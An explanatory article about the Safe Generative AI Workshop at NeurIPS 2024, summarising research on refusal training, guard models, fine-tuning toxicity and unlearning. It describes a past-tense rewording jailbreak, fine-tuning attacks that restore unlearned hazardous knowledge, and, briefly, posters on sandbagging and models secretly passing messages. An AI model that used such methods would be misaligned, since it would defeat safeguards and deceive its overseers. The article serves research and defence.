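# The Safe Generative AI Workshop at NeurIPS 2024

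## How the workshop was organised and what its programme contained

The Safe Generative AI Workshop, or SafeGenAI, was a one-day research meeting on the safety of AI systems that produce text, images and other data. It took place on Sunday 15 December 2024 at the Vancouver Convention Center, on the last day of NeurIPS, one of the largest annual conferences in machine learning. Eight researchers organised it. The programme had four invited speakers, nine short talks and 171 posters.

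NeurIPS ends with two days of workshops, each with its own organisers. Han, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) describe these in *NeurIPS 2024 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* as an informal place to discuss work in progress. Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* that they accepted 56 of 204 proposals and had to turn away strong ones on language models.

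A generative model produces text, images or other data. Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. Diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use one form of it, refusal training, to teach a model to decline harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. For further protection, developers can add a guard model, which labels a user's input or another model's output as safe or unsafe.

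### Organisers and aims

The eight organisers named in NeurIPS's *Safe Generative AI* listing were Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio, Bonaventure Dossou, Yilun Du, Dianbo Liu, Ling Pan, Tailin Wu and Dinghuai Zhang. The listing does not include their affiliations. Yoshua Bengio, the best known of them, was then scientific director of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and a professor at the University of Montreal, according to the seminar announcement *GSAI Seminar November 2024* (Lummis, 2024).

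On the workshop's own site for NeurIPS (2024), the organisers began their description with the belief, which they attributed to many AI researchers, that advanced AI could put human society at risk, "especially if these systems become smarter than humans". In the conference listing, they began with existing products such as ChatGPT, the image generator Stable Diffusion and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They wrote that these products had made many people more productive and had also raised serious safety concerns.

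After the opening, the two texts are nearly the same. Both describe how generative models help scientists design experiments and form hypotheses, and how these models have changed the habits of billions of people. Smarter-than-human systems do not come up again in either. The papers fit the conference listing much better than the first lines of the website, which might have led a reader to expect a meeting about losing control of powerful AI.

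### Other workshops on the same subject

In the listing, the organisers also justified the meeting by saying that there had been "no workshop focusing on this topic in the past two years", which is wrong if taken literally.

In July 2023 the organisers of ICML's workshop *Challenges in Deployable Generative AI* asked for work on the safety, robustness, fairness and privacy of generative models. (ICML, ICLR and CVPR are large conferences like NeurIPS, and CVPR is for computer vision.) That December NeurIPS hosted the first edition of *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), on the risks and harms of language models. ICLR's *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models* followed in May 2024. The topics in its call included adversarial attacks, privacy leaks, toxic speech and invented facts (ICLR, 2024), which is close to the list that SafeGenAI used a few months later.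 CVPR held *ReGenAI* (2024), the "First Workshop on Responsible Generative AI", in June.

On 26 July 2024, ICML (2024) hosted a Workshop on the Next Generation of AI Safety in Vienna. Its subjects included content moderation, training methods and safeguards for deployed models. A team of fifteen authors, including Dawn Song, an invited speaker at SafeGenAI, appears both in that workshop's programme and among the SafeGenAI posters.

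The organisers' claim is more defensible if read narrowly. The 2023 ICML workshop was about deployment in general, with safety as one part of it. SoLaR and the ICLR workshop dealt only with language models, and the Vienna meeting covered AI systems of every kind. None of these four was devoted entirely to the safety of generative models for both text and images. ReGenAI is harder to reconcile with the claim. The timing may also matter. Proposals for NeurIPS workshops were due on 7 June 2024, so if the organisers wrote the text for their proposal, the Vienna meeting had not yet happened, though the ICLR workshop and the first SoLaR had.

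Other workshops at NeurIPS 2024 also covered the subject. Those that Salim and colleagues accepted for the same weekend included Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents, New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning, and Red Teaming GenAI, which was about finding a model's flaws by deliberately attacking it. SoLaR returned too, one day before SafeGenAI. Seven posters from NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) appeared again at SafeGenAI under the same or nearly the same titles. The SoLaR organisers gave more room to the longer-term worries. They held a panel on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more capable models that resemble artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level on most tasks. They also showed several posters on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

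### The call for papers and the review

The Safe Generative AI Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2024) lists ten topics. Three concern content and its effects on people: harmful or biased output, bias and fairness more broadly, and the ethics of deploying generative AI. Two concern security: adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) and privacy risks. Three concern reliability: poor performance on inputs unlike the training data, too much confidence in what models generate, and general robustness. The last two are safe exploration, for example in scientific discovery, and evaluation.

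The workshop's list of topics does not explicitly include deception by models, hidden goals or loss of human control, although its website begins by discussing systems smarter than humans. The organisers left the list open, and some researchers submitted papers on deception and hidden goals.

The submission and review rules were ordinary for a workshop. Papers had to be four to eight pages long, excluding references and appendices. Review was double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers did not know each other's names, and went through OpenReview, a website that many machine-learning conferences use to handle submissions. The workshop was non-archival, so acceptance did not count as publication and authors could still submit the same paper to a conference. The organisers welcomed papers under review elsewhere, including at ICLR 2025, and excluded only work already published or accepted elsewhere.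 They recruited at least some reviewers through an open online sign-up form.

The time for reviewing was very short. The call gives a tentative submission deadline of 2 October 2024 and a notification date of 9 October, which leaves seven days. Liu (2024), in a mailing-list post titled *Neurips safe generative AI workshop*, gave the deadline as 4 October, which leaves five. It is unclear from either text which deadline the organisers finally used. They probably could not move the notification date, since NeurIPS's *Main Conference Paper Submission* (2024) timetable lists 9 October as the date for all workshops to accept or reject papers. But they chose the late submission deadline, as Han and colleagues had suggested 30 August for workshop papers.

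| Venue | Papers due | Decisions | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGenAI, by the website | 2 October 2024 | 9 October 2024 | 7 days |
| SafeGenAI, by the mailing list | 4 October 2024 | 9 October 2024 | 5 days |
| ICML 2024 workshop on AI safety | 30 May 2024 | 18 June 2024 | 19 days |
| NeurIPS 2024 main conference | 22 May 2024 | 26 September 2024 | about 18 weeks |

The main conference also gave authors a week to answer their reviewers, but the workshop had hardly any time for that. Two reviewers for each of the 171 accepted papers would mean 342 reviews in a week, not counting reviews of rejected papers. In that time, reviewers can judge whether a paper is on topic, makes sense and has plausible experiments, but they can't rerun the experiments and would struggle to check a long proof or a large appendix. Acceptance at SafeGenAI is therefore weak evidence that a result is right.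 Many of the papers may have been reviewed more carefully elsewhere, since the rules allowed parallel review, but that has to be checked paper by paper.

### The day's programme

The invited speakers spoke in the morning, with forty minutes each. Yoshua Bengio gave the opening remarks at nine. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, spoke next, followed by Chelsea Finn, who works on robot learning at Stanford, and Dawn Song, a computer-security researcher at Berkeley. The NeurIPS programme links to a video of each talk but has no titles or abstracts, and no written account of the talks seems to exist. The arguments the four made elsewhere at about that time are only context for what they may have said in Vancouver.

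Bengio was writing and speaking about catastrophic risk. In the June 2024 slides *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects*, Bengio (2024) called brains biological machines and saw no reason why people could not build AI at least as intelligent as themselves. A month before the workshop, Bengio gave an online seminar, announced by Lummis, on a possible safeguard called a "Bayesian oracle". Developers would train this system only to estimate the probability of an answer given a question and the available data, and it would have no goals of its own. A Bayesian system weighs rival theories by how well they fit the data and combines their predictions. Bengio asked whether such an oracle could give cautious upper limits on the probability that an action does harm, which could then be used to constrain an AI agent. The announcement also describes two ways this could fail. The true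 theory might carry so little weight that the combined estimate makes a dangerous action look safe, and a neural network that only approximates the oracle might become biased towards underestimating harm.

In a speech in Lisbon on 12 November, covered in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), Tegmark argued that developers should stop short of AGI and build "tool AI" that does particular jobs, under legally binding safety standards like those for medicines. Tegmark had already described the technical half of the proposal in *Provably Safe AI* (2023). A human writes a specification, and a powerful AI that nobody needs to trust writes the tool along with a mathematical proof that the tool meets the specification. A small, simple program then checks the proof, which is far easier than finding one. As a modest working example, Tegmark and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers,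 automatically extracted its method as ordinary code, and proved the code correct for all numbers. The scheme depends on someone being able to write down what "safe" means, which is much harder for a chatbot than for addition.

Less information is available about the other two speakers, Song and Finn. Song argued for a sociotechnical approach to responsible AI, which treats the technology and its social setting together, according to *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). Finn co-authored a paper in the 2023 programme of NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*.

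The nine selected talks, ten minutes each, took place after lunch. Four dealt with refusals or guard models, and the other five with backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model), constrained text generation, toxicity after fine-tuning, ethnic bias in hate-speech detection, and honesty in AI agents. The poster session took up the last two hours, with 171 posters on the programme.

### The posters

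The 171 posters include those for the nine selected talks. Sorted by title alone, the posters divide roughly as follows, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Posters | An example of what it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defences | 42 | jailbreaks, poisoned training data, guard models |
| Privacy, memorisation and copyright | 22 | how many pictures by an artist a model needs before it can imitate them |
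| Uncertainty and hallucination | 20 | whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong |
| Bias and fairness | 16 | stereotypes in generated images |
| Unlearning | 15 | making a trained model lose certain knowledge |
| Alignment and fine-tuning | 14 | keeping a model safe through further training |
| Evaluation | 10 | how to cheat on automatic benchmarks |
| Watermarks and detection | 9 | hidden signals that identify generated content |
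| Deception, goals and manipulation | 7 | language models that secretly pass messages to each other |
| Other | 16 | medical data, control of physical systems |

About a quarter of the papers are on attacks and defences. About four per cent are on deception, goals and manipulation, which is not surprising because the call for papers did not mention these topics, though one of these papers was given one of the nine talks. Scientific discovery received even less attention. The organisers included it in both descriptions and in the call, but no poster title mentions proteins, molecules or the design of experiments.

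Some posters were only loosely connected with safety, such as a dataset of questions about heart scans and a method for summarising web pages for search advertisements. This suggests that selection was fairly permissive, but how permissive is hard to say because the organisers do not seem to have published the number of submissions. There is also no trace of winners for the one to three best-paper awards promised in the call, or of a second edition of the workshop.

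Related meetings continued. The third SoLaR workshop took place in October 2025 at a language modelling conference in Montreal, according to COLM's *Third Workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) 2025* (2025). Yoshua Bengio was on the schedule of NeurIPS's *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025), a workshop on a much narrower subject.

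## Refusal training and guard models

Five of the nine selected talks tested either a chatbot's own refusals or a separate safety filter, such as a guard model. One covered refusals, three covered guard models and similar filters, and one covered language models that label hate speech, a task much like a guard model's.

### Repairing a gap in refusals

Developers can't cover every wording of every harmful request, so they train on a sample and rely on the model to generalise. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 harmful requests. Rewording the requests in the past tense raised the share that got a harmful answer from 1% to 88% over 20 attempts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

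They then tried to close the gap in an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning it on 394 reworded versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They also used 100 borderline but harmless requests about the same topics to measure over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

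| Refusals in the training mix | Attack success, GPT-4 as judge | Attack success, Llama-3 70B as judge | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

Every mix contained the same 394 refusals, and only the amount of ordinary conversation changed, with about 19,300 conversations in the 2% mix and about 900 in the 30% mix. Over-refusal therefore rose because the model was trained on less ordinary conversation. Going above 5% did not improve safety. The 2% mix was a reasonable compromise, with a lower attack success rate and less over-refusal than Meta's Llama-3 8B, which scored 27% and 19% respectively.

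These figures are fairly rough, since each request in a test of 50 counts for two percentage points. The starting rate seems to come from all 100 requests, because 47% of 50 isn't a whole number. The harmless requests were borderline, so 61% over-refusal doesn't mean the model would refuse most everyday questions.

The fine-tuned model refused requests that were not in its new training data, so a few hundred examples of the new wording were enough for it to recognise that wording elsewhere. Its original training data probably contained too few. Earlier studies had found that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models represent the same idea in two languages in nearly the same way internally, but must keep the tenses distinct. They tested neither this explanation nor whether the fine-tuned model resists other kinds of rewording.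 If it doesn't, developers have to find and patch each gap separately, and each patch may make the model refuse some harmless requests.

They also suggest that recognising a harmful answer may be easier than anticipating every wording of a harmful request. This supports using guard models, which also keep working if later fine-tuning weakens the main model's refusals.

### Calibration of guard models

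Many guard models are language models that produce a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The probabilities of the two words, rescaled to add up to 100%, give the model's confidence in its label. In a well-calibrated model, labels with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A company needs good calibration if it wants to handle doubtful cases differently, for example by sending them to a human reviewer.

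Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted a model's predictions into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Here N is the number of predictions, |B_m| is the number in bin m, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose a guard model makes 200 predictions that fall into two bins. The first bin has 150 predictions, with an average confidence of 96% and 80% of them correct, a gap of 16 points. The second has 50 predictions, with an average confidence of 65% and 60% of them correct, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 5, or 13.25%.

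The study covered nine open guard models and 12 public datasets. Six of the models could label users' prompts, and all nine could label answers. The lowest average error was 14.4% on prompts, by WildGuard, and 11.4% on answers, by MD-Judge. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Errors also varied widely between datasets. The first version of Llama-Guard, Meta's guard model, had an error of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. The models were usually overconfident, and several made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

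On prompts from jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of flagged items that are harmful and recall (R) is the share of harmful items that are flagged. Much of the ECE must come from correct labels with too little confidence. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at least 86.6% of the labels were right, so even 100% confidence in every label would give an ECE of at most 13.4%. A company that blocked only high-confidence flags could therefore let through attacks that WildGuard had labelled correctly.

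Under attack, the guard models were generally better calibrated on answers than on prompts, which supports the case for checking answers. But they did not always judge the answer separately from the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced the answer with a single space, Llama-Guard 3 gave it a 62.9% probability of being safe after a harmless prompt and only 16.4% after a harmful one, so the model was still largely rating the prompt.

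They tried to correct the confidence scores without retraining. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a number T before turning them into probabilities. With T = 2, a confidence of 96% becomes 83%, and the label stays the same. Choosing T requires some labeled examples. Temperature scaling helped most on answers, where it cut the first Llama-Guard's average error from 22.7% to 19.4%. For MD-Judge, already the best calibrated, it raised the error from 11.4% to 14.5%.

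Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It measures how the guard model rates an empty input, divides later probabilities by that rating and rescales them. It reduced the average error on prompts for five of the six models, though usually by less than three points. For WildGuard it raised the error from 14.4% to 24.1%, probably because WildGuard rates a blank prompt 99.5% safe, so the correction changes a rating of 99% safe to 67% unsafe. This shift towards "unsafe" helps on a dataset full of harmful requests but is very unhelpful on ordinary traffic.

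### A comparison of fifteen defences

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM (2025) asked whether large guard models are worth the resources they use. They compared 15 defences on harmful and harmless prompts, and trained four simple classifiers themselves. One was a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees and here used only the individual words in a prompt. The others were small, older language models: BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2. The team tested every defence on 11,387 prompts from the same collections as the classifiers' training data, and on 10,703 from other collections.

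| Defence | F1, familiar collections | F1, new collections | Recall, new collections | Precision, new collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 76% | 57% | 40% | 99% |
| GPT-2 | 92% | 72% | 76% | 69% |
| DeBERTa | 97% | 67% | 91% | 53% |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 83% | 47% | 50% | 45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91% | 56% | 94% | 40% |
| SmoothLLM | 59% | 16% | 56% | 10% |

The classifiers had an advantage on the familiar collections because they had trained on similar prompts. They also did better overall on the new collections than the much larger Llama-Guard 2 and IBM's own Granite Guardian, although Granite Guardian caught slightly more harmful prompts than DeBERTa. The small language models need about 370 to 550 megabytes of memory, compared with 26 gigabytes for Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that the team also tested as a filter. SmoothLLM, which alters each prompt several times and checks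 whether a chatbot refuses, can require ten extra runs of the chatbot per prompt.

Some of the drop in F1 comes from harmful prompts being rarer in the new test, not from the attacks being unfamiliar. Harmful prompts made up 16% of the familiar test but only 3.5% of the new one, and when they are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. This effect could be worse in real use if attacks are rarer still. Accuracy is also a poor measure when harmful prompts are this rare, since a filter that never flagged anything would have been right 96.5% of the time on the new collections.

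Zizzo and colleagues leave open how to interpret the result. The public datasets may represent real attacks well, in which case small classifiers perform well for their size. Or large guard models may generalise better, and the datasets are too limited to show it. The new collections contain only 376 harmful prompts, so the second possibility is hard to rule out. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) later criticised existing benchmarks on related grounds, arguing that they mostly use improvised lists of risks that have little to do with the safety policies organisations follow.

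### GuardFormer and custom policies

A bank may want its chatbot to avoid tax advice, which no general list of harms would include. *GuardFormer* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) presents a 512-megabyte guard model that can learn several such policies at once. The method, guardrail instruction pretraining, trains a small model on a very large number of invented policies before it learns the real one.

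O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, describe the method in detail for a model they call MultiTaskGuard. A policy has a name, a description, and lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour. From this a large language model writes prompts that comply with the policy and prompts that break it, each with a label and a reason, and then reviews its own labels. The team used Llama-3 70B to produce a million examples covering 251,000 policies. The small model trains on the policy description, the prompt and the reason together, with a loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) in three parts:

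L = λ₁·L_words + λ₂·L_stability + λ₃·L_label

The first part penalises wrong guesses at hidden words in the text. The second penalises wrong labels and also predictions that shift when the input changes very slightly, and the third penalises only wrong labels. The λs set the weight of each part. The reason often reveals the label, for instance by opening with the statement that the prompt is unsafe. But a new user prompt comes with no reason, and the description of the method does not specify what takes its place.

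After this pretraining, the model needed fewer than 1,000 examples of a new policy, and it worked best when the team adjusted only its final layer. The 2024 abstract gives average F1 gains of 21.07 points over GPT-4o and 29.64 over Aegis-LlamaGuard, a guard model from Nvidia. The 2025 results for MultiTaskGuard on seven public datasets show almost identical gains, so the two models are probably the same or very similar.

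Nearly three quarters of MultiTaskGuard's average lead over GPT-4o comes from the two toxicity datasets, where it scored above 97% and GPT-4o about 43% to 46%. On two of the three general content-safety datasets, the models scored within a point of each other. The team had written the training policies to match the datasets' own categories where these were available, which may have helped the small model learn each dataset's definition of toxicity. On the team's own benchmark, which includes financial and tax advice, MultiTaskGuard led by 4.5 points, which is still a good result for a model of its size. The claim that synthetic training data beats real data is weaker, because with the better base model, MultiTaskGuard scored 90.5% when trained on synthetic data and 90.3% when trained on real data.

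Later research has continued on both small filters and filters that adapt to different policies. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that small filters trained on synthetic data can match or beat larger ones. *GSPR* (2025) still classed Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard as having fixed lists of harms. *DynaGuard* is a guard model for policies that users write themselves, and its developers report results close to those of leading reasoning models in a fraction of the time. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem as GuardFormer and aims for filters that carry over to new policies and subject areas.

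### Ethnicity and hate-speech labels

A filter can also make more mistakes with some people's speech than with others'. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested this with 3,000 English sentences from online forums, 600 of them hateful. They made an explicit and an implicit version of each sentence for African-American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean speakers, which gave 15,000 sentences of each kind. The explicit version named the speaker's ethnicity before the sentence, while for the implicit version Llama-3 8B rewrote the sentence in a dialect. Four general-purpose language models then labelled the sentences as hateful or not, and the team counted how often the label differed from the one for the original sentence.

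| Model | Labels changed, ethnicity stated | Labels changed, dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 12–24% | 12–15% |
| Llama-3 70B | 3–4% | 9–13% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10–13% | 20–23% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 2% | 8–11% |

The ranges cover the five ethnicities. Larger and newer models changed their labels less often, and dialect usually had more effect than a stated ethnicity. The exception was the smallest model, which changed 24% of its labels when the speaker was named as African-American and 13% when the speaker was named as British. This is the clearest evidence of bias in the study, because only the stated ethnicity differed.

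The dialect results are harder to interpret because the rewriting could change the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about shooting children became a milder one about a "bashing" in the British version, and the label changed from hateful to not hateful. The new label may be correct. In 372 cases, Llama-3 8B returned a refusal instead of a rewritten sentence, which could account for up to 2.5 percentage points of the changes. Malik and colleagues checked a sample by hand and thought the rewrites kept the meaning, but they had no comparison group of sentences reworded without dialect, so it is difficult to separate the effect of dialect from the effect of any rewording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that rewording matters a great deal for refusals.

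The direction of the label changes also matters, because a platform silences people when their harmless sentences become "hateful" and lets abuse through when hateful sentences become "not hateful". Malik and colleagues contradict themselves on which was more common. They state in their introduction that harmless sentences changed more often, but they report in their results that hateful labels changed on most models, while harmless ones mostly stayed the same on the two strongest. They found that harmless sentences with African-American or Jamaican markers were more likely to become "hateful" than those with other markers.

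### Filters in commercial use

Commercial filters, like refusals, can miss harmful requests that have been reworded. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested o1-mini and o1-preview, reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2024 with a filter on incoming messages. The filter blocked 78% of the direct harmful requests on average, but only 27% of the reworded ones. The models answered many reworded requests, though often with less useful detail than earlier models.

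Two years later, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026, that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. The pause was meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's existing models stayed available, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

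## Fine-tuning, unlearning, constrained output and watermarks

Two of the selected talks and several posters dealt with changes to the main model or to how it produces output, unlike guard models, which leave it unchanged.

### Toxicity after fine-tuning

Anyone can download an open model such as Meta's Llama and fine-tune it, for example to improve its German. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested whether this makes a model's output more toxic. They compared 28 versions of six small models, two each from Google, Meta and Microsoft. These included the developers' chat models and, where available, base models, as well as chat models that they fine-tuned further themselves and two popular public variants of each chat model.

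Each version responded to 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection, and another 1,000 came from its most toxic prompts. The other 400 concerned race, gender, age and religion. A hate-speech classifier scored each response from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic.

They did their own fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

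| Model | Base model | Developer's chat model | Chat model after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' tuning had lowered toxicity in all four models with a public base version. Further fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset raised toxicity in five of the six chat models, including a tenfold rise in Gemma 2 2B. It fell slightly in the sixth, Llama-2, but the change was within the margin of error.

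Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations and leave the choice between them to future work. If fine-tuning makes a model lose its safety training, its toxicity should move back towards the base model's rate. If the model instead picks up patterns from the new data, different models should end up at similar rates. Their figures fit the second explanation better. Gemma 2B ended well above its base rate and Llama-2 well below, while all six models finished between 5.8% and 8.8%. But they trained each model only once. The names of five of the Dolly models also suggest that the team started from compressed versions, which may account for part of the change.

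The public variants were harder to predict. An "uncensored" Llama-2 produced toxic output for 10.0% of prompts, but a Gemma 2 2B variant with a similar purpose did so for only 0.8%. One Phi-3 variant rose from 3.5% to 10.0%. None of the public variants' documentation included safety results, so a user could not have known about these differences.

The rates in everyday use would be lower, because many of the prompts were chosen for their toxicity. On the random sample, the Dolly models gave toxic responses to between 1.4% and 3.7% of prompts. The classifier detects abuse of particular groups, so the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning also made the models more willing to give dangerous instructions.

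### Negative preference optimization

In unlearning, developers use further training to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or dangerous biology. The surest method is to train a new model without the unwanted data, but this is too expensive for large models. Most researchers approximate it with a "forget set" of examples to lose and a "retain set" of examples to keep, and minimise a combined loss:

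L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The simplest choice for L_forget is log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Minimising it, a method called gradient ascent, makes the unwanted answer less likely. But the logarithm has no lower limit, so training can go on pushing until the whole model breaks down. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss (NPO) that cannot fall below zero:

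L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))

Here π_ref is the probability under the model before unlearning, β is a positive constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training averages the loss over the forget set. Each update is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

w = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

With β = 1, the weight is 1 at the start and falls to 0.18 once the answer's probability is a tenth of its original value, so training slows as the model unlearns the answer. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when removing half of the training data, while earlier methods had struggled to remove a tenth.

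Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, a poster at the workshop, found two problems with using the old model as the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so every weight is close to 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. It also puts too much effort into answers that the old model barely knew and too little into those it had memorised well. Their version, SimNPO, drops the reference and divides by the answer's length |y|, counted in tokens (words or parts of words):

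L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−(β/|y|) · log π(y|x))

w = (1/|y|) · 2π^(β/|y|) / (1 + π^(β/|y|))

The weight now depends on how likely the model still is to produce each token of the answer. Short answers get more weight, which helps because NPO did worse on them.

When Fan and colleagues removed 5% of the TOFU data from a model, SimNPO scored 0.99 on "forget quality", against 0.79 for NPO. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the data, so at 0.99 the test found no difference, though there may still be one. General usefulness was 0.58, against 0.57 for NPO and 0.62 before unlearning. Within that average, overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.54 on questions about authors the model was supposed to remember.

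SimNPO was also less thorough on a benchmark of news articles. The model's score for knowledge of the removed articles fell from 62.9 to 44.8, while a model retrained without them scored 33.3.

### Whether unlearned knowledge returns

A model may stop giving an answer because the information is no longer in its weights, or because training has only suppressed it. An ordinary test can't distinguish these cases, but further training can. Suppressed knowledge can return after training on related text that doesn't contain the missing information, whereas a model that has lost the knowledge would have to learn it again.

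Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on small amounts of harmless public text that did not contain the answers to the test questions. They tested the models on 70 questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. One model averaged 5.9 before unlearning, 1.0 after unlearning with NPO and 5.1 after fine-tuning. The researchers had applied NPO with LoRA, which they found easier to reverse. But when they unlearned with gradient ascent on all the weights, fine-tuning still raised the score from 1.3 to 6.2.

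They also ran a small experiment that suggests why this happens. They trained a model on lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they trained it on text that included "Anthony" but not "Mark". With enough of this training, the pair came back in every test if it had appeared seven times in the original data, and in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them.

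A second poster, by Che, Casper and colleagues, covered more methods. Its later version, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3 8B by measuring accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gives about 25%. The table shows four of the eight methods.

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to the model | Conversation quality (0–1) |
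|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Every unlearning method that left the model usable could be reversed by more than 30 percentage points within 16 steps of fine-tuning. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, was much harder to reverse, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation. Some of the fine-tuning used papers from the forget set, so the models may have relearned some of the material. However, 16 steps is very little training, and Hu and colleagues got a similar result without giving the models the answers. Che and colleagues also found that models trained to refuse harmful requests were vulnerable to tampering.

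Later studies mostly confirm these results. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced one model's accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9% to zero, but relearning restored it to 78.2%. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that attacks on the weights of unlearned models often restored nearly all the original accuracy. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that RMU models regained 27 points, and that some models that seemed to resist relearning had stopped working properly, much like TAR.

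Researchers who develop unlearning methods can argue that durability is improving. When Fan and colleagues retrained their models on a fifth of the forget set, SimNPO's forget quality fell more slowly than NPO's. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a more direct approach, based on sharpness-aware minimisation. Training finds the small weight change that would restore the most forgotten knowledge, then adjusts the model so that even this change restores little. A newer method in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) had the lowest recovery on TOFU when the attacker had both forget and retain data. The same study warns that a model can look robust against an attacker who has only retain data, yet reveal most of the forgotten content to one who also has some forget data.

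Some tests may also underestimate how well unlearning works. The survey *SoK* (2025) discusses attacks that optimise a model's numerical input directly. These attacks can make a model produce almost any text, so their success doesn't prove that the model still had the knowledge. Hu and colleagues note that they could restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences on the topic.

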